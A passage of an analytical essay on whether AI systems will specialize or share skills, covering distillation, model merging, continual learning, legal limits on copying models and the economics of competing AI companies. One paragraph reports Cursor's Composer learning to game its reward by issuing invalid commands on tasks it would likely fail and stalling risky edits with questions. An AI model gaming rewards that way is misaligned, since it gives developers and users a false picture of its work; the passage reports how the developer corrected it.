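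Another remedy was to use the original model as an extra teacher on unrelated questions. When the researchers added coding questions, the student improved on five of eight benchmarks outside its training and lost only 0.18 points on school-level mathematics. The frozen teacher in *Branch and Consolidate* serves a similar purpose, so that method may cause less forgetting than the plain distillation that Wang and colleagues tested. But Liang and colleagues measured only the six capabilities for which they had trained specialists, so their recovery rate would not reflect a decline in any others.

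### Using two skills on one job

A generalist should have its clearest advantage on jobs that need two skills at once, such as the malpractice claim that depends on both a scan and an insurance policy. But it has this advantage only if it can use a skill from one domain while working in another. A student model could learn to read scans and policies without getting any better at a case that involves both.

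Wang and colleagues tested three pairs of skills. They distilled each skill separately and then gave the student tasks that needed both.

In the first test, the student learned to write code and operate software tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which requires both, its score rose from 6.63 to 8.05, while its teacher scored 9.84.

In the second case, the student learned mathematics and how to work with long documents. Its score on a general test of long documents rose from 40.50 to 56.20, and its score on school-level mathematics rose from 83.40 to 95.53. On two tests of mathematics in long documents, its score rose from 55.38 to 60.63 on one and fell from 50.88 to 49.75 on the other.

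In the third, the student learned to code and to work with long documents. It improved at both, but on questions about long bodies of code it scored 44.00, the same as before. Its two teachers scored 50.00 and 58.00.

In the three tests, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. That gap may exaggerate the difficulty of combining skills, because the teachers were separate models rather than specialists branched from the student, and they may have been good at the combined tasks from the start. Comparing the trained student with the original student is more informative. The student improved on two of the four combined benchmarks, stayed level on one and got slightly worse on one.

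Models trained on both skills together by reinforcement learning had the same weakness, ending up 26% below the best teachers on average, compared with 24% for distillation. All of these students had eight billion weights, and larger models might combine skills better. But in a small preliminary run with a 235-billion-weight model, Wang and colleagues saw no sign that the limits on generalizing beyond the training become minor in larger models.

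A small experiment shows that a network may have the capacity for a combined skill and still not learn it from its teachers. The researchers trained a three-layer network on two arithmetic operations, A and B, but never on A followed by B or B followed by A. Networks that learned from separate teachers got about 80% to 90% of the combinations right and then stopped improving. A network that practised both operations together by reinforcement learning eventually did better. A network trained directly on the combinations got all of them right.

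Developers may therefore need to train a generalist on jobs that combine its skills, as well as on each skill alone. If every pair of skills needed its own training, the work would grow quickly, since 10 skills make 45 pairs and 100 skills make 4,950. The mixed results suggest that some pairs combine without this training, but they don't show how to predict which ones will.

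## Sharing what separate copies learn at work

DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's specialist models had finished learning before the public used the models that combined their skills. People learn much of what they know on the job. If AI systems come to do the same, premise 3 has to hold for thousands of instances working at the same time, each doing a different job and learning different things.

By default, an instance has nothing to share. It loses its context when the job ends, and MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that a model's weights stay fixed once it is in use. If one instance spends a morning finding out that a client never answers the phone, the next has to find it out again.

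*Continual learning* is learning that goes on after deployment and lasts beyond a single task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes one round of it as

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights, $s_n$ for anything saved outside them, $e_n$ for new experience and $U_n$ for the procedure that updates the system. Copies can therefore share what they learn through the weights, by pooling their training updates or retraining on records of their work. They can also share it outside the weights, by passing on written notes or copying each other's context.

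### Pooled updates and Hinton's comparison

Geoffrey Hinton thinks digital minds have an enormous advantage in sharing what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he describes thousands of identical agents that each study different data. Each agent works out how it would change its weights to absorb what it has seen. The agents average these changes and all apply the result, so they stay identical and each benefits from what the others saw. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

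Brains can't do this because no two are wired alike, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. In a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. Digital copies exchange trillions of bits a second, which he says makes them billions of times better at sharing. The abstract for his University of Bristol lecture, the *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, says "millions of times". Taken literally, the bit rates from the interview give a ratio of at least 100 billion, so all of these figures are best read as rough illustrations.

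They also measure how much the copies send, which can be far more than the copies learn. Suppose one copy reads a 100-bit sentence and changes a trillion weights in response. The change depends only on the sentence, the training procedure and the starting weights, so an identical copy could work out the same changes from the sentence alone. Sending the changes saves the second copy that work but adds no information about the world. If 1,000 copies pool their updates, each processes one thousandth of the experience and benefits from all of it. The gain in learning is closer to a thousandfold than a billionfold, which is still far beyond anything people can do.

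Averaging dilutes what only a few copies have learned. If one copy in 1,000 would raise a weight by 0.1 and the others would leave it alone, the average rises by 0.0001. A lesson that many copies learn from different jobs will survive, but a detail that only one copy learns, such as that a particular client never answers the phone, will probably leave almost no trace. Pooling therefore suits skills that are useful in many places.

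The exchange itself can be quick. A trillion weights at two bytes each come to 16 trillion bits, which would take 16 seconds at a trillion bits a second. The copies need to exchange updates often, because the changes are only comparable if every copy calculated them from the same weights $W$. In that case, averaging the copies' updates is equivalent to calculating one update from all their experience together:

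$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L_i(W) = \nabla\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(W)\right)$$

Here $L_i(W)$ is the error on copy $i$'s experience, and $\nabla$ gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. A company can therefore get the same result by pooling the copies' experience, as long as it does so before the weights change.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, comes close to this with Tab, a model that suggests code to programmers. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. A model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model seems to have learned mainly to withhold suggestions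 that programmers would have rejected.

### Retraining on records of use

Cursor uses a similar process for Composer, a larger model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Software collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint and turns users' reactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the weights, and Cursor tests the new checkpoint before releasing it. In a comparison with users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

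These gains are modest, but they came from ordinary use of a model that its developer had already trained extensively. The signal is also noisy, so Jackson and colleagues need large batches to see any progress, and a single instance's experience contributes little. They work quickly because training on records from an earlier version of the model would be off-policy, which they expect would make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps users.

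Retraining can only pass on what the reward captures, and sometimes it passes on the wrong lesson. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer gave a software tool an invalid command. Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor corrected both problems, but until it did, every copy could pick up the same bad habit and affect more people than a mistaken human employee would.

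Five hours is unusually fast. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), developers rarely, if ever, update deployed weights. Each update needs training infrastructure and a new round of performance and safety tests, and it may damage what the model has already learned.

### Written notes and copied context

*Learning on the Job* proposes leaving the weights unchanged and connecting the model to an external memory. The system learns from signals that businesses already have, such as whether a customer accepted a solution or an employee had to correct a draft. When an instance fails at a task, the correct resolution can also be added to the memory afterwards. Later instances look up whatever seems relevant and read it as part of their context. They can use a lesson as soon as it is stored, without waiting for the model to be retrained.

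A note loses whatever the writer couldn't put into words, as people's notes do. An instance must also find the right note and ignore the wrong ones. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) deals with agents that revise written instructions for themselves as they repair programs, and that must decide which tasks should use each instruction. For example, advice that helps with errors at the end of a list might distract an agent when the fault is in how the program sorts the list.

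Large products already used notes by mid-2026. PaperAgent, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs*, reports that a new memory system in OpenAI's ChatGPT raised its rate of successful recall from 41.5% to 82.8%. Anthropic added a feature that lets its agents review their history after a session, which reportedly raised task completion sixfold at Harvey, a legal technology company. A rate that rises sixfold can't have started above 17%, so that result reflects a hard set of tasks more than the usual benefit of notes. The ChatGPT figure measures recall, and remembering one user's affairs well doesn't teach the system anything about its other users' work.

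Copying an instance's context loses much less. If two instances have the same weights and the same context, they assign the same probabilities to every possible next token, so the second can take over where the first stopped. An operator could copy the context of an assistant that has worked on a case for a week into a thousand new instances, and each would have the same information about the case. Copying the text takes moments, but each new instance still has to process it or receive the results of that processing.

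Combining contexts is harder than copying one. Suppose a context window holds a million tokens and each of 1,000 instances has accumulated 50,000 tokens of experience. Only 20 of those contexts fit into one instance. The rest have to be summarized, and summaries have the same weaknesses as other notes. A larger window postpones the problem. The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* likens enlarging the window to treating amnesia with a bigger notepad. Even a skill description that fits may not be usable by another instance. One commenter on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* pointed out that an instance might describe a skill in terms that depend on other things it has learned, which an instance without that background could misread.

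A model may also learn less from its context than it would from training. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a series of situations that they could each try only once. Updating the agents' weights as they worked helped them more with later situations and caused less forgetting than leaving the lessons in context. The test used a single adversarial task, so it doesn't settle which method is better in general.

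### Forgetting, and copies that drift apart

Updating weights risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new badly damages an ability the model already had. *TSRL* (2026) traces the idea to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Suppose one weight works best at 0.8 for contracts and at 0.2 for scans, and the error is the square of the distance from the best value. Training on contracts first moves the weight to 0.8. Training only on scans after that moves it to 0.2, which raises the error on contracts from zero to 0.36. The scan training doesn't penalize this error because none of its examples involve contracts. Training on equal amounts of both would leave the weight at 0.5, with an error of 0.09 on each. A real network can often do better than this compromise because it has many other weights.

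Pooling therefore prevents some forgetting. If one update includes this week's contracts and scans, neither skill overwrites the other just because it came later. Next month's update can still overwrite both unless the developer includes some of the old examples in it.

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. *TSRL* notes that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on example answers, for similar progress on the new task. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, explains that off-policy updates tend to pull a model far from its original behavior, while on-policy training disturbs it less. But reinforcement learning can still cause a lot of forgetting. Wang and colleagues' mathematics specialists, trained this way, lost over 11 points on competition problems outside their training.

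Averaging separate copies can also produce a wrong model from correct ones if each copy updates its own weights and nobody keeps them synchronized. Suppose a model's answer depends on the product of two weights, both 0.5 at the start, and the right product is 1. One copy learns this by raising the first weight to 2, and another by raising the second weight to 2. Both copies are now right, but if an engineer averages them, each weight becomes 1.25 and the product is 1.56. If the copies had averaged their changes after every small step, both weights would have risen together to 1, and both copies would have been right.

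The two copies here became incompatible because they learned separately, even though they started from the same checkpoint and learned the same thing. Copies with different jobs would have more reasons to diverge. Pari and colleagues' specialists also merged less well after long training. Kozodoi and colleagues' results suggest that small adapters and a suitable merging method can delay this problem, but the copies in their experiments trained for a limited time on prepared data, and years of separate work might make copies diverge much more.

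The same LessWrong commenter objected to Gietelink Oldenziel that instances might no longer be able to exchange individual skills if continual learning works by updating each instance's weights. The only option would then be to clone an instance that had learned something important. Cloning would still be very useful, but an operator who replaced 1,000 different copies with clones of the best one would lose whatever the other 999 had learned. Distillation could recover some of it but would require another round of training.

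### Continual learning in late 2026

In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) of Google present a new model design that they hope will "mitigate or even completely avoid" catastrophic forgetting. In a related paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026) propose that a model should periodically stop taking input and move what it has learned from its context into its long-term weights. They had made an earlier version public in September 2025.

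Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes the process, which Google publicized in October 2026. While awake, the model stores new information in fast, temporary components. During sleep, it activates spare sets of weights and distills the information into them, so that new facts don't have to overwrite old ones. It then clears the temporary components for reuse. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model generates practice material that mixes domains, then trains on the samples that pass a filter.

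In one test, the model learned to translate a series of languages it had never seen. Its performance on the earlier languages hardly fell, whereas ordinary fine-tuning and learning from context both led to forgetting. This is good evidence that one model can keep adding skills, at least over a short series. The reported tests did not involve thousands of copies that share memories during sleep. A model of fixed size also has a limited number of spare weights, so a longer series could still cause problems.

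Other researchers let models help change their own weights. In MIT's SEAL, a model writes its own training material from new information and then trains on it. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports a more direct approach from November, in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them itself. Its best edit raised its score on 490 mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model ended five of the eight sessions by withdrawing its edit, and every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

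The same article describes an experiment that comes closer to sharing a skill as a small file. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a large gain from so few changes may mean that the small model already had much of the ability but used it badly. Astra wrote the edit for that particular model, so another model, or a copy that had since changed, would probably need a different one.

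Products in late 2026 thus retrain one model on many users' interactions, as Cursor does, or keep notes outside the weights. Neither approach yet achieves what Patel has in mind. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever, who runs the AI company SSI, imagined releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel suggested that if instances learned every job this way and then pooled the results, one model could do them all. Sutskever agreed that the right goal is a mind that can learn any job, and he thought its wide use could bring very rapid growth. He did not explain in his answer how the instances would combine what they had learned.

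### General skill and local knowledge

The commenters on LessWrong disagreed partly about what knowledge there would be to combine. Gietelink Oldenziel, who expects one machine to switch among many jobs, thinks the knowledge specific to each job is mostly about who the clients and colleagues are and what they want, so a short summary would convey most of it. He thinks anyone who expects job-specific context to matter a great deal is betting against the bitter lesson.

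His critics doubted that models could keep up with new contexts. They also argued that a receiving instance's context window eventually fills up, and that putting everything into the weights could cause forgetting on a global scale. He answered that continual learning would presumably solve the forgetting, but that was the point in dispute. One critic listed things that other instances don't know by default, including a company's internal documents, users' preferences and an instance's own earlier reasoning.

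These positions conflict less once we distinguish general skills from local knowledge. A *general skill*, such as reading a new kind of scan, is useful wherever the same work is done. *Local knowledge* is about a particular place or time, such as which doctor prefers a phone call, how the parts of a company's code fit together, or who won last week's election. A hospital in another city would benefit from the general skill but have little use for most of the local knowledge.

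One system can serve many workplaces without holding all their local knowledge in its weights or context. Suppose there are a million workplaces, each with a million tokens of records, about the length of eight novels. At four bytes a token, all the records would fit on an ordinary four-terabyte hard drive, and each instance would need to load only those for its own job. Real workplaces may produce far more, but an operator can add drives. So Gietelink Oldenziel is probably right that one system could switch between very many jobs, even if no single instance could hold all the contexts at once, as his critics argue.

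Files also suit knowledge that goes out of date. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) points out that the task often stays the same while the world changes, so a learner must decide which of its beliefs no longer hold. A file is simple to correct, but correcting one fact in the weights may affect others. Synapse, a method from researchers at Georgia Tech, updates the weights by training a model on articles and questions about new events. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers tested it on invented events from 2030 to 2035, so that no model could already know the answers. Gemma 3 answered 79% of the questions correctly with Synapse, compared with 54% with a leading alternative method. The advantage was greatest on questions that required connecting several events. A database lookup still worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed.

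Premise 3 requires copies to combine general skills but not local knowledge, because a system that takes over a job only has to load that job's records, if their owner allows it. Pooled training of general skills already works in products, though the published gains are small and take hours or longer rather than milliseconds.

The distinction is less clear when local knowledge changes how someone works. A programmer who has spent years with one codebase knows where the files are, but she also has habits and a sense of what will break that notes may not convey. Training a model on that codebase might convey them, but an operator who does this separately for each client will end up with models that differ in skill. Jackson and colleagues are already exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations and kinds of work whose code differs from the usual patterns. Training on real use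 makes this easy, because a company that can train a model on everyone's pooled interactions can also train one on a single customer's.

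## Who is able and allowed to copy a skill

Premise 4 is that anyone who wants to combine skills is free to do so. This is nearly true within one company, because the company owns all of its models. Another company may be unable to get what it needs, and a law or contract may forbid it from using what it can get.

Different methods of copying a skill require different kinds of access. Merging models requires their weights. Some developers publish these, including the makers of the Olmo, Qwen and Llama models in the experiments above, but the companies with the strongest models mostly keep theirs secret. Distilling a model requires its outputs, which any paying customer receives. Training on what instances have learned at work requires records that often belong to the customers who supplied the work.

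### Sutskever and Patel on who gets the gains

When Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever in November 2025, they discussed whether one company would end up with all the skills. Patel had already described a model whose instances learn every job and pool the results. He asked why the first company to get such a model working would not get all the gains.

Sutskever said that when one AI company has made an advance, others have scrambled to produce something similar, and competition has pushed prices down. He expected this to happen again. He also said that "competition loves specialization" and that companies would compete by occupying different niches, as in markets and in evolution. One company's AI might be much better in some complicated area of the economy, a second's in another, and a third's at litigation.

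Patel started to object that a humanlike learner could learn any of these things. Sutskever agreed, but said each company would have used a huge amount of computing power and experience to get very good at its specialty. A rival would see how much that took and decide not to start learning the same things.

Patel answered that many companies would then have to get the learner at the same time, so that each could start in a different direction. If one company got it first, he thought, that company could feasibly have instances learning every job in the economy. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but still had a strong intuition that events would go another way. The only further reason he gave was that practice differs from theory.

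Sutskever's two replies describe different outcomes. Several companies will have much the same skills if rivals catch up by producing similar things, but their skills will differ if they avoid one another's specialties. Later in the interview, he said that current models resemble one another because companies pre-train them on the same data, and that differences start to emerge during reinforcement learning, where companies make different choices. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on what it costs a company to learn a skill that a rival already has.

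### When a rival stays out

Suppose salvage contracts are a niche worth 100 to a sole supplier. With two suppliers, competition lowers prices and each earns 30. Learning the skill costs 50, so the first company to learn it makes a profit of 50. A second company would earn 30, for a net loss of 20, so it stays out even if its AI could learn the skill equally well.

The fixed cost of learning then affects companies as it did people. In Rosen's model, a skill earns its owner less if they use it for fewer hours. A company that can copy a skill is not limited by hours, but a second supplier has to share the market, so it earns less from the same investment.

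Now suppose that the rival can copy the skill from the first company for 5.

| | Rival must learn the skill | Rival can copy the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the rival | 50 | 5 |
| Rival's profit if it enters | −20 | 25 |
| Does the rival enter? | No | Yes |
| First company's profit | 50 | −20 |

After the rival enters, both companies have the skill, but the first company earns only 30 from a skill that cost it 50. If it had expected this, it would not have learned the skill, and the rival would have had nothing to copy. So although making more copies inside a company makes more skills worth learning, cheap copying by rivals can make those same skills not worth learning.

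The first company doesn't need permanent protection. If it has the niche to itself for a fraction $s$ of the skill's useful life, it recovers the cost of learning when

$$100s + 30(1-s) \geq 50$$

which means that $s$ must be at least 2/7. If the skill stays valuable for a year, about 15 weeks alone in the market is enough. Nor does a barrier have to make copying impossible. The rival stays out as soon as copying costs more than 30.

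The result also depends on how fiercely the two companies compete. If they sell identical copies, customers may choose on price alone, leaving neither company much beyond its running costs. If each earned 3 instead of 30, a copying cost of 5 would keep the rival out. So even when copying is cheap, a rival will enter only if it expects to offer something different or avoid a price war.

The first company and its rival could not agree on a price for a license, because sharing the niche would cost the first company 70 and earn the rival only 30. The first company might instead sell its whole business to someone who could make more than 100 from it. Where barriers to copying remain, a company that wants every skill may therefore have to buy its competitors. The hospital and the law firm in the earlier example do not compete, so they could license their models to each other without losing customers.

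### One company in every niche

Patel's scenario differs from this example in two ways. First, his learner covers many niches, and may learn additional ones cheaply. Suppose there are 100 niches like the one above. Learning the first costs 50, but each later one costs only 10 because much of what the AI knows carries over. A company that already knows one niche can then enter a specialist's niche, earn 30 and keep 20 after the cost of learning, so the specialist's investment of 50 no longer keeps the company out.

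Second, one company may start well ahead. If it alone has the cheap learner, it can learn all 100 niches for 1,040 and earn 10,000. Other companies would have to pay 50 to learn each niche and would lose 20 in every one they entered. The leader therefore holds all the skills, although no law or secret prevents other companies from learning them. Sutskever's point about investment now favors the leader, since nobody wants to repeat the learning the leader has already done.

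This lasts only until another company gets an equally cheap learner. The second company would also pay 1,040 to learn all 100 niches and would earn 3,000 by sharing those niches. Customers could then choose between two companies whose AI systems have the same skills.

Sutskever's outcome follows from different numbers. Suppose there are 100 niches, and each costs 50 to learn, however many a company already knows. Ten companies start together, and each can learn ten niches a year. They do best by choosing different niches, and after a year every niche has one supplier that no rival wants to challenge. At that speed, a single company would need a ten-year lead to learn all 100 niches before anyone else began. If it could learn 100 niches a year, a one-year lead would be enough. Who is right therefore depends on how quickly one company can learn many jobs, how much each job helps with the next,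 and how long the company's lead lasts. Neither man estimated any of these in the exchange.

Sutskever did say that when one company succeeds, others will learn that something different is possible, even if they can't see how to do it. Recent leads also seem to have been short. A week after the interview, Patel (2025) observed in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the three leading AI companies change places every month or less, with others not far behind. He thought that something, perhaps hiring from rivals, rumors or reverse engineering, had so far kept any one company from pulling far ahead.

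That is evidence for Sutskever's view that several companies will survive, but it comes from a period when no company had a learner like the one Patel imagined. A reader replied that much of the progress so far had come from data available to everyone, and asked whether this would change once AI systems could improve algorithms as well as a typical human researcher.

### What companies can keep to themselves

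In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel asks why a company that can create any worker it needs would pay another company's markup. Part of his answer is that intellectual property becomes more valuable when labor is easy to copy. General Motors can hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it likes, and in Patel's scenario it could copy an AI with equal skills. But it couldn't get Tesla's driving model, or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it, unless it stole them. Patel therefore expects industry-specific knowledge and data to become a company's main protection against competitors.

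Today, an engineer who moves to a rival has to leave her files behind but takes her skill with her. An AI system can't move to a competitor this way, so its skill stays with the company. As AI systems replace engineers, skills could therefore become much easier to copy within a company and harder to move between companies. Hiring from rivals, which Patel thinks may have helped keep the race close, would matter less.

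Distillation makes it harder for a company to stop others from copying its model's skills, because the company can't sell the model's answers without letting customers see them. US law gives the company only partial control over what customers do with those answers. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026), a law student's article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that distilling a rival's model "is not obviously illegal".

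Copyright is little help to the model's owner. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 2026. Tiwari concludes that a model's answers have no copyright protection. Human authors have copyright in their books, but in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) a federal court in California held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, though keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

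Trade secret law may protect weights, but a company can hardly claim that the answers it sells to the public are secret. The closest precedent Tiwari finds is *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote on Compulife's website, but the defendants had someone collect 43 million of them and built a competing service. The appeals court accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret and that collecting so much of it was improper. An AI company's paying customer is in a stronger position than those defendants because the company has expressly allowed the customer to ask questions. Tiwari considers it an open question whether the number of questions alone can make asking them improper.

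Contracts address the problem more directly. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, OpenAI's agreement generally prohibits customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Tiwari writes that the other major providers have similar terms. But a contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a company that gets the outputs from someone else may not have broken any agreement. The main American law against computer intrusion covers only unauthorized access, and a paying customer has authorization.

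Two bills in Congress target distillation only by foreign adversaries or other foreign entities of concern, so neither would cover one American company distilling another's model. Tiwari proposes a narrow law against large-scale extraction that aims to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, interoperability testing and benchmarking. Until Congress passes such a law or a court decides a case on distillation, an American developer can rely on secrecy to protect its weights but has much weaker legal protection for the outputs its customers see.

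### How well the barriers have held

The clearest public case between American rivals is Elon Musk's courtroom admission that xAI distilled OpenAI's models. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that he made it under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers. He first called distillation a general practice among AI companies, then said xAI had "partly" used it, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Admits xAI Used OpenAI Models for Grok Training*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, so he had little reason to exaggerate. His testimony doesn't establish how much distillation improved xAI's models.

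Other evidence comes from companies that say rivals have copied them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of improperly collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The campaigns targeted the abilities that most distinguished Claude from other models, including coding and using software tools. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

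If the account is accurate, these companies targeted a rival's particular strengths, as the example predicts when copying is cheap. Sutskever's argument would suggest that they would look for empty niches instead. Anthropic says distillation can provide such abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently, but it published no measurement of how much the three companies' models improved. It also competes with them and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

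In a September 2026 advisory quoted by CyberScoop, three US security agencies made the broader accusation that distillation is at the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges as lacking a factual or legal basis and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation.

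Even if the accusations are true, the copies may be worse than the originals. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), but that their makers cannot replicate the originals' full capabilities (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

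In the distillation experiments in *Branch and Consolidate*, students that learned only from the specialists' written answers kept far less of the gain than those trained by the full method, which requires the specialists' weights and token probabilities. Outsiders usually have neither. But an outsider whose model is far behind may still gain a lot from written answers alone.

Suppose instead that the rival in the entry example can make only an imperfect copy, which earns it 15 and leaves the first company with 60. After paying 5 to copy, the rival still makes a profit of 10. The first company also makes 10 after paying 50 to learn the skill, so it has a reason to keep learning new ones. Slightly imperfect barriers may therefore allow both copying and continued investment, with the copier remaining somewhat less skilled.

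Developers have also strengthened their defenses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence of a fall of around 90% to 99% in the data that distillers collected from Claude. If this made copying 10 to 100 times as expensive, the cost of 5 in the example would rise to between 50 and 500, and the rival would stay out. But the reported fall is Anthropic's own estimate, and it measures the data taken from Claude, not what rivals paid or how much their models learned. In the same announcement, Anthropic accused another Chinese company, Z.ai, of trying to distill Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

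A rival may also be able to get the same skill elsewhere. Later in October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Sources cited in the coverage said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the two companies toward OpenAI. IBTimes UK stresses that the claims rest largely on anonymous sources and that no one has published technical records to support them.

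If the report is right, one company's defenses do little to protect a skill that several companies' models share, because a rival can learn it from whichever model is easiest to distill. This gives the leading American developers some reason to coordinate. Fudan University describes a joint effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against unauthorized distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A skill that only one company's model has is easier to guard, since rivals can't learn it from any other model. Barriers may therefore preserve differences in narrow skills for longer than differences in general ability.

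### Permission to learn from customers

Patel's answer to Sutskever also assumes that a company can pool what its instances learn in every job. When those instances work for other businesses, their experience includes the customers' documents, decisions and mistakes. The company that owns the model may not have the right to train on all of this.

The law limits some copying. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts reuse for incompatible ones. A hospital that lets an AI read scans to treat its patients has not necessarily allowed the supplier to use those scans to train a model for other hospitals. Lawyers and doctors also have duties of confidentiality, and a business can forbid its supplier by contract from training on its records. Sending the supplier changes to the model's weights instead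 of the records may protect some private details, but the supplier's model still gains the skills learned from the customer's work.

Customers may also refuse to let a skill be copied for commercial reasons. Suppose two law firms use the same supplier's AI, and one earns 100 from salvage contracts because it has the best methods. If the supplier teaches those methods to the other firm's instances, each firm earns 30. The first firm loses 70 and the second gains 30, so the second could not pay the first enough to agree. The first firm would do better to insist that the supplier keep its experience separate.

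Pooling becomes worthwhile when many of the users who benefit don't compete with the customer who taught the lesson. If 100 law firms in other countries would each gain 1 from the same methods, the total gain would be 130, and the supplier could collect enough from all the users to compensate the first firm for its loss of 70. Hospitals in different cities have even less to lose by sharing what their instances learn about reading scans, as long as patients and the law allow it. Pooling already happens on a large scale in programming, as Cursor's retraining shows. A lesson about editing code may help many users without giving away what makes any one user's product valuable.

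Premise 4 is therefore least likely to hold in jobs where a business's methods are its main advantage. An AI supplier could still work for every such business by training a separate version of its model for each one. It would then own many models with different skills, without permission to combine them.

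## Reasons to specialize that do not depend on learning costs

Suppose that copying a skill takes no time or resources, skills combine without loss, and everyone gives permission. The argument then depends on premise 5, that no other cause is strong enough to make AI systems specialize. Several other causes would remain. Most make systems divide tasks, fewer make them differ in skill, and hardly any require separate owners.

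### Comparative advantage

Two AI agents write legal briefs and diagnose patients. In a day, the first can write 6 briefs or make 3 diagnoses, and the second can write 4 briefs or make 4 diagnoses. The first agent therefore gives up 2 briefs for each diagnosis it makes, while the second gives up only 1, so the first has a comparative advantage in briefs and the second in diagnoses.

| | First agent has | Second agent has | Total |
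|---|---|---|---|
| Each splits its day evenly | 3 briefs, 1.5 diagnoses | 2 briefs, 2 diagnoses | 5 briefs, 3.5 diagnoses |
| Each does one job all day | 6 briefs | 4 diagnoses | 6 briefs, 4 diagnoses |
| They then trade 2.5 briefs for 1.75 diagnoses | 3.5 briefs, 1.75 diagnoses | 2.5 briefs, 2.25 diagnoses | 6 briefs, 4 diagnoses |

Each agent ends up with half a brief and a quarter of a diagnosis more than it could make by splitting its day.

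Now suppose that copying and merging give both agents the higher of their two output rates for each job, so that each can produce 6 briefs or 4 diagnoses a day. Either agent then gives up 1.5 briefs for each diagnosis. Together they produce 6 briefs and 4 diagnoses whether they each split their day evenly or do one job each, so they gain nothing by trading.

That total is no higher than what the original pair produced by trading. Merging raises output only when demand doesn't match the agents' strengths. If customers want 8 briefs, the second original agent has to spend half its day on briefs and can make only 2 diagnoses. The merged agents can write the same 8 briefs and make 2.67 diagnoses.

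On Becker and Murphy's view, most comparative advantage among people comes from specialized learning, so a perfect merge would remove most of it. Unequal hardware can restore the gain from trade, but not if it speeds up every task equally. If the second agent's computer ran twice as fast, it could make 12 briefs or 8 diagnoses a day instead of 6 or 4, and a diagnosis would still take as long as 1.5 briefs. If extra memory instead let it read scans twice as fast but write briefs no faster, it could make 6 briefs or 8 diagnoses. The two agents would then produce 6 briefs and 6 diagnoses if each split its day evenly between the tasks, but 6 briefs and 8 diagnoses if the first made only briefs and the second only diagnoses.

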